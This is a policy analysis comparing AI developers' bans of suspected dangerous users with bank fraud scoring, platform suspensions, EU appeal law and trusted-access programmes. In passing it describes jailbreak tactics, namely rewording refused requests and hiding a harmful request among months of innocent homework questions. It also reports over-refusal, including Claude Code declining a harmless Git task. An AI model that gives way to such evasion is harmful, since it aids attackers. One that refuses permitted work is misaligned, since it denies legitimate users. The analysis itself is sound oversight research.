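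The absurd result comes mostly from assuming that every dangerous user would succeed and that a ban would stop them. If a ban had only a 1% chance of preventing an attack, the threshold would rise to about one in 200,000. Nobody knows whether the right figure is 1%, 10% or 0.01%, so a developer could justify almost any policy by choosing a figure to suit it. A bank can't choose its figure this way because it can look up the price of the camera.

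### Why payments are easier to judge than people

Payment fraud is common enough to provide plenty of training data. Europe recorded 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year when researchers followed the people on its list, and AI developers have almost no confirmed bioterrorists to train a model on. A bank that changes its model can also see within months whether losses have fallen. Any one mistake does limited harm, because the average fraudulent card payment in Europe was €76 and the bank can refund it. If the bank declines a legitimate payment, the customer can usually repeat it.

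The most important difference is that the bank can ask Elena whether she made the payment, and she wants the bank to catch the thief. When an AI developer suspects someone of planning an attack, the suspect is the account holder. Sending a code to their phone could help the developer detect a stolen account, but not find out what the account holder intends.

Authenticating payments seems to reduce fraud. In the first half of 2025, the fraud rate was 0.006% for authenticated card payments and 0.018% for others, according to central bank data reported in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authentication, because banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. For bank transfers, the EBA and ECB found higher fraud rates among authenticated payments, probably because banks authenticate the riskier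 ones.

Fraudsters also learn to pass the check. UK Finance says criminals trick customers into revealing their one-time codes, although it credits the codes with reducing the average loss. Across all types of card fraud, that loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record.

Quick decisions also give fraudsters quick feedback. In one case that Han and colleagues describe, a fraudster whose payment failed tried again with a different card, then with a different card and device. The third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. Other fraudsters build up a history of ordinary-looking payments before they misuse an account. Someone looking for a jailbreak could use either method, by rewording a refused request or by surrounding it with months of homework questions.

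Refunds protect customers better in some countries than in others. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, according to UK Finance. In the European figures, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others.

### Declined payments and late disputes

If the bank declines Elena's payment and she gives up, no one files a dispute, and the bank may never learn that the payment was genuine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A model trained only on approved payments can keep declining genuine payments like hers. Bans on AI accounts create the same problem, as described earlier, but banks have a way round it.

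Ant International used that method in a live test from June to October 2026. It randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the company did not act on the models' scores, so the researchers could see which payments turned out to be fraudulent. In this phase, the new model's recall was 29.79%, compared with 7.39% and 16.52% for the older models. From August, the company used the scores to decide which payments to act on. The rate of chargebacks by value was 28% lower with the new model than with the weaker older model.

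The company could do this because it could afford to lose some money for eight weeks. An AI developer can't let someone finish a biological weapon to find out whether its classifier was right. The developer could, however, ask reviewers to examine a random sample of accounts that the classifier had not flagged, without telling them which accounts were in that sample. That would give a better estimate of how reviewers treat harmless users, though reviewers would find very few dangerous ones.

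Han and colleagues counted losses recorded by 25 October, only 11 days after the test ended, so they must have missed some late disputes over the last payments. This shouldn't affect the comparison much, because the same cut-off applied to all three models. But the same delay could lead a bank that looked only at its own recent losses to conclude wrongly that fraud was falling.

One solution is to train two models, the first on the small number of alerts that investigators have checked in the past few days and the second on the much larger number of older payments whose outcomes customers have had time to report. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* combines their scores in a weighted average. The first model helps the bank keep up with new kinds of fraud, but its training sample is unrepresentative because investigators mostly check payments that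 already seemed suspicious.

An AI developer has its reviewers' decisions, which are similar to the investigators' quick verdicts, but it has no equivalent of the later disputes. A classifier trained only on the reviewers' decisions learns to reproduce them, including mistakes such as treating vaccine research as weapons work.

### Scoring the customer instead of the payment

The Dutch payment company Adyen scores people and businesses that sell through online platforms. Its guide *Identify and mitigate user risk* (2023, since updated) describes how each account holder gets a score from 0 to 100. Warning signs include a phone number on a high-risk list, an unusual number of payments that card issuers refused as fraudulent, and a bank account in a different country from the billing address.

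Each warning sign in the score has a weight that reflects how severe the harm would be if the suspicion were correct, and platforms can change the weights or add signs of their own. The score is therefore not a probability of fraud, and a seller with a score of 80 isn't necessarily twice as likely to be a fraudster as one with 40. A platform has to find out how often sellers with a given score turn out to be dishonest before it can use the score in the cost rule for Elena's camera.

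Adyen says that a score of 100 doesn't confirm fraud, and reaching 100 triggers no automatic action. The platform is supposed to review the case and decide whether to stop payouts, suspend the account or demand stricter identity checks. But platforms can also set up automatic responses to individual warning signs, so a seller could lose access to their earnings before anyone has looked at the case.

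Links between accounts can drastically raise a user's risk score. In Adyen's own example, user A has a score of 20. User B then signs up with the same bank account, so Adyen groups the two together and gives both a score of 100, even though A has done nothing new. The platform needs to know about the link if A and B are criminals using several identities, but they could also be a married couple with a joint account who sell different things.

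Sharing a bank account with someone the platform has previously suspended also raises a score sharply. This is a reasonable way to catch people who return under a new name, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to do. But one wrongful suspension can then lead to the suspension of a business partner or relative who shares the account.

Strong links can be good evidence. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* includes a version of its model that looks for rings of related fraudulent payments. This version caught about 20 more frauds than the main model, with only about four more false alarms. In that study, links counted against payments. The consequences are larger when a link counts against a person, who may have no easy way to break it. For an AI developer, a shared payment card might be a good reason to check whether a banned user has returned, but a shared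 university network would be a poor one, because thousands of innocent people use it.

In December 2025, Adyen began a pilot that adds information about users' devices, including battery levels and whether they use a VPN, which hides a user's location. The company hopes to identify fraud farms, where criminals run many plugged-in devices at once. A phone that is always charging may be useful evidence alongside other signs, but without them it could just as easily belong to a shopkeeper who keeps it behind the counter.

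### When a bank suspects money laundering

Banks have to look for money laundering as well as fraud, but with laundering they lack most of the advantages they have with card payments. No victim complains to the bank when a customer launders money. If the bank's software flags an account and an investigator finds the activity suspicious, the bank has to send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

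Banks send large numbers of these reports. British authorities received about 870,000 in the year to March 2024, and American authorities received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. Only a minority seem to lead to visible action. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators followed up about 10% of reports in Europe. A 2018 survey of 19 American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their lobby group, found that the police or other agencies had followed up with the typical bank on 4% of its reports.

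These figures show how little banks learn from reporting. A bank that hears nothing back about most of its reports can't use them to improve its model, as it can use Elena's dispute. The figures don't show that 90% or 96% of the reports were wrong, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and they may find an old one useful years later when the same name comes up in another case. The banks also had an interest in showing that the reporting rules were wasteful.

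Banks also have an incentive to report too many customers. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a criminal, but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer in good faith.

The Banking Protocol, a British scheme with a narrower purpose, has clearer results. Bank branch staff use it to call the police when they think a criminal is tricking a customer into handing over money. UK Finance counts 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which led to 136 arrests and saved customers £58.8 million. About one call in 88 led to an arrest, but the scheme mainly aims to protect customers, and it saved them an average of almost £4,900 per call.

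### Closed accounts and fraud markers

A bank may close an account after filing one or more reports about it. For example, a man who runs a busy takeaway might deposit thousands of pounds in cash every week, which the bank's software may not easily distinguish from money laundering. The bank can close his account if it decides he is no longer worth the risk, without proving that he has committed a crime. The profit on a small business account may not cover even a few hours of an investigator's time.

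Often, the bank can't tell a customer why it closed his account. In Britain, bank staff can commit the crime of tipping off if they reveal a suspicious activity report and doing so is likely to harm an investigation. The secrecy protects investigations, because a money launderer who knows about a report can move the money. It also prevents an innocent customer from producing receipts that might have explained the suspicious activity.

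Under new British rules, banks and other payment companies generally have to give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, before ending an open-ended contract made since 28 April 2026. They also have to explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, and a bank doesn't have to explain itself if doing so would break the law. The rules should help customers dropped for being unprofitable or controversial, but the takeaway owner may still get no reason, because the exceptions cover the kind of suspicion that led to the closure.

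An account closure can have worse consequences if the bank also records a fraud marker with Cifas, a British organisation through which banks and other companies share warnings about suspected fraudsters. A marker can stay on file for six years and make it hard to open an account elsewhere. Many of the people at risk are money mules, who let criminals move money through their accounts, sometimes without understanding what they have agreed to. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 mules in 2025.

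A bank must meet a higher standard to file a Cifas marker than to close an account. Cifas requires the bank to have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and evidence clear enough that it could confidently report them to the police. A customer who thinks the bank did not meet this standard can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes with financial companies and can tell the bank to remove the marker.

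AI developers should copy this distinction. A company may reasonably restrict one of its own accounts on fairly weak evidence if the restriction is brief. It should need much stronger evidence before it passes a name to other developers, because a wrongly banned scientist could then lose access to every major model. The scientist should also be able to complain to someone outside the company that made the accusation.

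### When European law treats a score as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

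In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman's score to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

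The Court disagreed and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with someone. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation of her score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

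A company can't refuse to give a customer an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it thinks the explanation would reveal one, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer can see.

These rulings could matter to AI developers with European users, although both concerned credit scores. If software banned a virologist without any human involvement, the main question would be whether losing the account affected them as significantly as being refused credit. It might if their work depended on the account. If an employee had approved the ban, the developer could argue that the decision wasn't fully automated. That argument would be weaker if the employee approved almost every ban the software proposed, because the reasoning in *SCHUFA* depends on how much influence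 a score has in practice. The Court hasn't yet applied that reasoning to a score that a company calculates and uses itself.

The kind of explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would be useful to the virologist. A developer might say that it would not have restricted the account if the virologist had not asked 14 questions in May about how a virus spreads through the air. The virologist could then send the grant agreement for the research behind those questions. But an attacker could use the same explanation to learn which questions to avoid, so a developer would have good reason not to give it to everyone. If a regulator or a court could see the full reasons, someone other than the developer could at least check them.

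## Account suspensions on social media and cloud platforms

Social media companies close far more accounts than AI developers do. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, whereas Facebook removed 1.3 billion in the last three months of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021). Closing an account that a spammer's software has just opened harms no innocent owner. But platforms also close real people's accounts by mistake, and those people can lose years of photographs, a business or even their phone service. In the European Union, they can now take many of these decisions to an independent body.

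### How Facebook scored accounts by their connections

A spammer can easily give a fake account a plausible age, photograph and number of friends, but can't easily control what those friends do. *Deep Entity Classification*, by Xu and colleagues, most of them Facebook employees, describes a detection system that Facebook built on this difference. An account's owner controls its direct features, such as how many friend requests it sends, but mostly doesn't control its deep features, such as how many requests its friends send. The system computed more than 20,000 deep features for each account from the people, groups, devices and internet addresses linked to it, and from whatever was linked to those.

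The final score did not use direct features. In an earlier experiment, a spam model flagged almost everyone who posted a link, because spammers often post them. Facebook could drop the misleading feature because it had thousands of others, but an AI developer that ignored the content of messages would have little else to judge accounts by.

Facebook had too few reliable examples to train a model directly on so many features, so it trained in two steps. First, a neural network learned from about 32 million accounts marked as abusive and 260 million presumed to be harmless. The abusive labels came from methods that took little effort, such as user reports, patterns from known attacks, and simple rules like one against sending friend requests too quickly. When reviewers checked a sample of these labels, 90% to 95% were correct. The network condensed the features into 32 numbers. A second model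 then used those numbers to learn from 240,000 accounts that trained reviewers had judged individually.

In a test with the threshold set so that 95% of flags were correct, adding the second step raised the share of abusive accounts caught from 22% to 50%. A model that used only each account's own behaviour couldn't reach that precision at any threshold.

An AI developer could try the same method, with automatic flags as the easily obtained labels and reviewers' decisions as the ones that take more work. At least 90% of Facebook's easily obtained labels were correct, but in the opening example only about one flag in 10,000 was. A model trained on those flags would mostly learn to recognize harmless biologists. Careful reviews of 240,000 randomly chosen accounts probably wouldn't include a single dangerous user.

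The 95% figure also depends on the test, in which half of the accounts were abusive. About 5% of active accounts on Facebook were abusive, and at that rate only about half of the accounts flagged at the same threshold would have been abusive. Facebook seems to have used a stricter threshold in practice. Its reviewers checked random samples of flagged accounts for a month, and precision never fell below 97%.

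The trade-off was lower recall. Xu and colleagues estimate that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive with the system in place, and that 5.2% would have been without it. The system therefore caught roughly 27% of the abusive accounts that other defences had missed.

The system led Facebook to deactivate hundreds of millions of accounts. At 97% precision, about 3 million of every 100 million flagged accounts would be mistakes. Flagged users could complete a check or ask for a human review. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the system's decisions hard to understand, which would also make them hard to explain to users.

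These results describe Facebook as it was in 2021, and its parent company, Meta, may have changed the system considerably since then.

### Why one dangerous person is harder to find

At Facebook's base rate, a precision of 97% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 590. If one user in 10 million were dangerous, only about one in 17,000 flags with the same ratio would be correct.

A flag on a lone attacker would probably be less informative than a flag on a spammer. Spammers need many accounts, so they use software to open them in batches, often from the same internet address. A person planning violence may need only one account, which may have real friends and years of photographs. Xu and colleagues left such people out of their study by excluding real users who break the rules without having been hacked, because there are relatively few of them and other systems deal with them.

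*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) considers whether the same approach could help protect children, and points out that people can label an account as abusive only if the abuse has some observable effect. Spam has such an effect because other users see it. An AI developer can see a user's questions, but not what the user does in a laboratory afterwards.

Facebook could also check some of its predictions by leaving a random sample of flagged accounts open, much as Ant International did with payments. It didn't do this for every kind of abuse, because accounts left open could cause harm.

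Connections between accounts could still help an AI developer find networks of fake customers, such as the one a Chinese company used to access Claude. But links to flagged colleagues would be weak evidence against a virologist, as would a shared university network.

### The fathers Google reported

Platforms also scan what real people upload. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's genitals because the child needed medical treatment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", according to Gizmodo's summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*. Google rejected his appeal. It had also reported him to the American clearing house for child exploitation, which passed the report to the police.

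Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his Google phone plan, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The police got warrants for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator tried to reach him, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, according to a *Times* passage quoted by Slashdot. Mark found out about the investigation from a letter that arrived in December.

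Google also reported a father in Houston over photographs he took for medical reasons, and the police cleared him too. But the EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent it evidence that the police had cleared him. Both fathers were still locked out when the *Times* published its investigation in August 2022, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

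Mark's photographs were new, so Google couldn't have found them by matching them against a database of known abuse images. Its software had to classify them by what they showed, and a picture taken for a doctor may look the same as one taken for an abuser. The EFF reports that Google employees also looked through Mark's other photographs of family and friends. This exposed much more of his private life, but the most useful evidence was the doctor's request.

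A police finding that no crime occurred is some of the strongest evidence a company can get that it made a mistake. Google could set stricter rules than the criminal law, but it should then have told Mark which rule the medical photograph broke. Similarly, police feedback to AI developers would help wrongly reported users only if the developers acted on it.

Google now reviews appeals in child-abuse cases up to twice. Users can add information to the second appeal, but Google closes any later appeals. Users who appeal must let Google examine the data in their account.

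### Meta's bans for child exploitation

In 2025 Instagram and Facebook users around the world complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 of them contacted the broadcaster. Some had lost treasured photographs or access to their businesses, and some feared that the police would come.

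The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that over 36,000 people signed a petition about the bans, and that in July Meta removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children. Neither figure shows how many bans were wrong, because people can sign a petition without having lost an account and most of the removals may have been justified. But if 1% of the removals had been mistakes, Meta would have wrongly linked 6,350 accounts to the sexual exploitation of children.

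Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied that there was a wider problem. According to TechRound, it often declined to comment on individual cases but restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. Those reversals suggest that Meta could correct mistakes quickly when a journalist asked about them. Other users often needed a paid subscription, Meta Verified, to speak to a person.

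A Calgary DJ, Talon Doak, told CTV News that he appealed immediately after Meta disabled his business account, citing its rules on child sexual exploitation and nudity. Meta had told him to expect a result in a day or two, but he was still waiting about 130 days later.

A ban can cause harm even after the account is restored. A man named Faisal still worried that his ban could appear in a background check, according to a BBC report republished by RTC 89FM. A scientist banned by an AI developer for "biological weapons" could have the same fear. A notice that named the restricted activity, such as detailed help with growing a virus, would be less damaging and more accurate, because a classifier can recognise the activity more reliably than the motive.

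### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decisions. A platform that suspends a user over a post must tell them which rule or law it thinks they broke, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how they can contest the suspension.

Claire can then complain to the platform. If her complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform has to reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the response to her complaint, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide it, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

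She can also go to a certified dispute body, usually for free, or to court. Platforms pay most of the cost of the dispute procedure and must take part in good faith, but they don't have to follow the result.

The Act also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that is obviously illegal without detailed analysis. They have to warn the person first, and the suspension should last only for a reasonable time. When deciding, they have to consider at least four things:

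- how many illegal items the person posted in a given period
- what proportion of the person's posts these items made up
- how serious the violations and their consequences were
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell

These criteria don't apply directly to every ban, since platforms also suspend people for breaking the company's own rules. The Act's preamble also lets platforms set stricter measures for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. Similarly, an AI developer wouldn't want to wait for repeated violations before suspending a user who asked for help releasing a pathogen.

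The criteria are still a useful test for an account score. Proportion is the criterion most often missing from the scores described so far. It protects heavy users from being judged by their accidental flags, but proportion can also mislead, as an example with three invented chatbot users shows.

| User | Flagged messages | All messages | Proportion flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who uses the chatbot for everything | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
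| Attacker who hides questions among homework | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Virologist | 60 | 200 | 30% |

The student and the attacker have the same number and proportion of flagged messages, and the virologist looks far worse than either. A developer has to read the messages to see that the student was asking about a film plot and the attacker about avoiding a DNA supplier's checks. A low proportion of flags is therefore a good reason to be more lenient with a heavy user whose flags are minor, but not to excuse one very serious request. Developers also shouldn't penalize a specialist just for asking a high proportion of dual-use questions.

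### How often platforms and dispute bodies reverse decisions

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, European users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) takes these figures from the European Commission. The figures combine suspensions with decisions to remove a post or show it to fewer people.

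Dispute bodies report much higher rates. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the disputed content. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default.

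User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. This figure comes from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an article by Eder, Russo and other staff from User Rights and a company that sells moderation software. Both organisations benefit if platforms take dispute settlement seriously. The 88% in the table is calculated from the Appeals Centre's totals.

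| Decisions counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the platforms themselves | about 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions it could review | 35% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases it could review | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults | 88% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% |

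Default decisions, which go to the user when a platform doesn't send evidence, affect the results most in suspension disputes. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. It decided for the user in 35% of those it reviewed. Including the roughly 5,000 defaults raises the figure to about 98%, which mainly reflects how rarely platforms sent evidence. The 35% is more informative, but the reviewed cases may not be typical because platforms sent evidence for so few disputes.

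The centre also reviewed complaints about posts that platforms had left up, and overturned 63% of those decisions, compared with 52% of decisions to remove content. The overall reversal rate therefore includes decisions that were too lenient as well as ones that were too strict. A score for dangerous users could also err in both directions.

As with appeals against Anthropic's bans, none of these percentages is an error rate, because people choose whether to complain. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly suspended users and 2% of the others complain, the platform receives 296 complaints. If it decided every complaint correctly, it would reverse 34% of the contested suspensions, although only 2% of all its suspensions were wrong.

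The reversal rate can also understate the error rate. If 2,000 of the 10,000 suspensions were mistaken, the true error rate would be 20%. But if only 200 of those users complained, along with 1,800 people who had broken the rules, and every complaint was decided correctly, the reversal rate would be 10%.

A decision in the user's favour may not change anything. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%, according to Eder and colleagues. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got the result they wanted, compared with 69% for TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms follow its decisions. Those decisions take 65 days on average.

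The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, where a false accusation does the most damage. Someone whom Meta has wrongly banned over such material has to find another dispute body that accepts the case or go to court.

The evidence is another difficulty. In a suspension case, the Appeals Centre asks for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. This was enough to decide the case of a Romanian TikTok user suspended for hate speech. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the account.

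The last item is much less useful if a platform acted because of a pattern. A system like Facebook's could flag an account because of its connections, so there might be no offending post to send. The last question a virologist asked before a ban might be harmless, and an outside reviewer would need to see the earlier questions that raised the score. Some platforms have argued that the dispute rules don't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Appeals Centre says this is wrong.

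### Does the Act cover AI chatbots?

The Act covers at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission named it a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to public security and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

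ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its 159.1 million search users in the EU, but people also use it for conversations without web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a system related to search. If so, the assessment could include the risk of wrongly banning people, and outside researchers could request data to study that risk.

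Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't give its users all the appeal rights in the *Digital Services Act*. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. The rules on complaints, dispute bodies and warnings apply only to online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. There is a good argument that ChatGPT is a hosting service, because it stores conversations. The platform rules fit it poorly because those conversations are private. They fit OpenAI's store of customised chatbots better, because users publish those for other people.

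OpenAI already applies some of the EU Digital Services Act's rules to ChatGPT. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint process, but doesn't specify which ones. OpenAI also includes warnings in its suspension total, so readers can't tell from it how many people lost access.

OpenAI's practice partly resembles the Act's rule for repeat offenders. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, warned the user and could close the account if the violations continued, with a person reviewing any appeal. It said staff had usually confirmed the individual violations that led to a closure. OpenAI didn't say whether it considered what share of the user's activity those violations made up.

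If OpenAI banned Claire for her private questions about viruses, she would have a reasonable claim to an explanation but a weaker one to an outside review under the Act. She might also be able to use the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, which don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a platform. The Appeals Centre couldn't help her because it doesn't cover chatbots. A dispute body that did would need a biologist who could assess her work, a way to make OpenAI hand over the whole relevant history, and secure access to it.

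## Verifying legitimate users: trusted access and DNA order screening

A developer can withhold sensitive help by default and offer it to people, such as virologists, who show that they need it for legitimate work. It then doesn't have to judge them by their questions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic now run several programmes of this kind, and companies that sell synthetic DNA have checked their customers in a similar way for much longer.

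Unlike risk scoring, an access programme only has to examine the people who apply, and it can require them to show a passport, name their employer and explain why they want access.

### Biology: access through an institution

OpenAI offers biologists two levels of access, both for organisations only. At the first level, an approved organisation uses OpenAI's mainline models. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a verifiable identity, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The organisation must also confirm that it has a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for watching for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

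According to OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, select institutions approved for access may get more detailed answers from the models on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and continues to monitor for abuse.

The second level is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models built for life science research. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block answers in real time on its flagship models. Customer vetting is therefore the main safeguard, although the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

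Before granting access, OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, intended use and security, and runs business and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Afterwards it looks for signs of misuse, including use that doesn't match the approved purpose. For example, questions about how a virus spreads through the air would stand out if they came from a laboratory approved for cancer genomics, even if each was harmless on its own, though they would be normal from a virology laboratory. If it finds such signs, OpenAI can ask for information, narrow the access or revoke it.

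GPT-Rosalind left preview on 11 September 2026 and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). Qualified organisations without an enterprise account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages, which should help smaller laboratories.

Scientists without access to GPT-Rosalind give up only a modest amount of raw ability. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, the updated GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In medicinal chemistry the scores were 27.5% and 25.1%, and on a virology troubleshooting test GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5. For a virologist, the main benefit of access is probably that GPT-Rosalind answers questions that GPT-5.5 may refuse.

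Anthropic's arrangements for biology are less developed. In August 2026 it said that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions, and that biologists would have to use the less capable Opus models. It was working with the American government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic had considered individual exceptions before. In May 2025 it described manually vetting some users for access to models without its classifiers, and in 2026 it told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that their projects might be eligible for exemptions. Specialists in metabolic disorders, whose questions Fable almost always blocked, would be obvious candidates for these exemptions.

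### Cybersecurity: three tiers, one of them open to individuals

Anthropic's programme for security professionals is much more detailed. It had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced that level with three. The table summarises Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as updated on 6 October.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks | User limit | Target for a decision |
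|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming security flaws | Photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie; business details for organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | The above, plus evidence of a professional testing team and background checks on staff | 75 | Two weeks |
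| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The above, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a review with the American government | 25 | None |

At every tier, Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted security work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

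The penetration testers described earlier, who steal passwords with the owner's permission, belong in the Red Team tier. Once they are approved, the classifiers misclassify them as criminals less often or not at all. But approval initially covers only their employer's systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service it offers.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to individual security professionals as well as organisations, according to OpenAI's help page on safety checks. A company with a managed workspace can use it only for approved internal work and can't extend access to its customers. Approved users may still be subject to OpenAI's other safeguards.

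Neither company's published biology programme gives individuals a comparable route. This may be partly because independent security researchers leave a public record that anyone can check, such as credits for the flaws they have found. The harm from a mistake could also be much greater in biology. But a person without a laboratory can't grow a virus, and many independent biologists work only with data.

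### How much verification reduces false alarms

In the opening example, about 61,700 of the 100,000 biologists, about 120 ordinary users and all 100 dangerous users got three or more flags. Suppose the developer verifies some of the biologists but none of the dangerous users, and stops counting the verified biologists' dual-use flags.

| Change | Unverified biologists with three flags | Share of flagged accounts that are dangerous |
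|---|---|---|
| None | 61,700 | 1 in 620 |
| Verify 80% of biologists | 12,300 | 1 in 126 |
| Verify 95% of biologists | 3,100 | 1 in 33 |
| Verify nobody, but cut the classifier's flags on biologists by 85% | 860 | 1 in 11 |

If the developer verifies 80% of the biologists, about 49,400 people who would have got three flags are no longer suspects. But 99% of the innocent people still under suspicion are unverified biologists, who will tend to be those the programme doesn't accept or who never heard of it.

 

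The last row shows that a better classifier can do more than a large verification programme, because a biologist who rarely gets one flag almost never gets three. The 85% comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about that much. The effect on professional biologists was probably much smaller, since the update mostly helped with everyday health and educational questions. The table also assumes that the improved classifier still catches every dangerous user.

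Even so, a developer shouldn't make up for a careless classifier by asking users to verify their identity for harmless requests. Helton (2026) reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that in April 2026 Claude Code refused to help a security researcher look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a common programming tool, and that the error message suggested applying for verification.

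### Insiders and impostors

Verification confirms who people are and where they work, but not what they intend. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. A researcher in his position would probably have passed every check described here.

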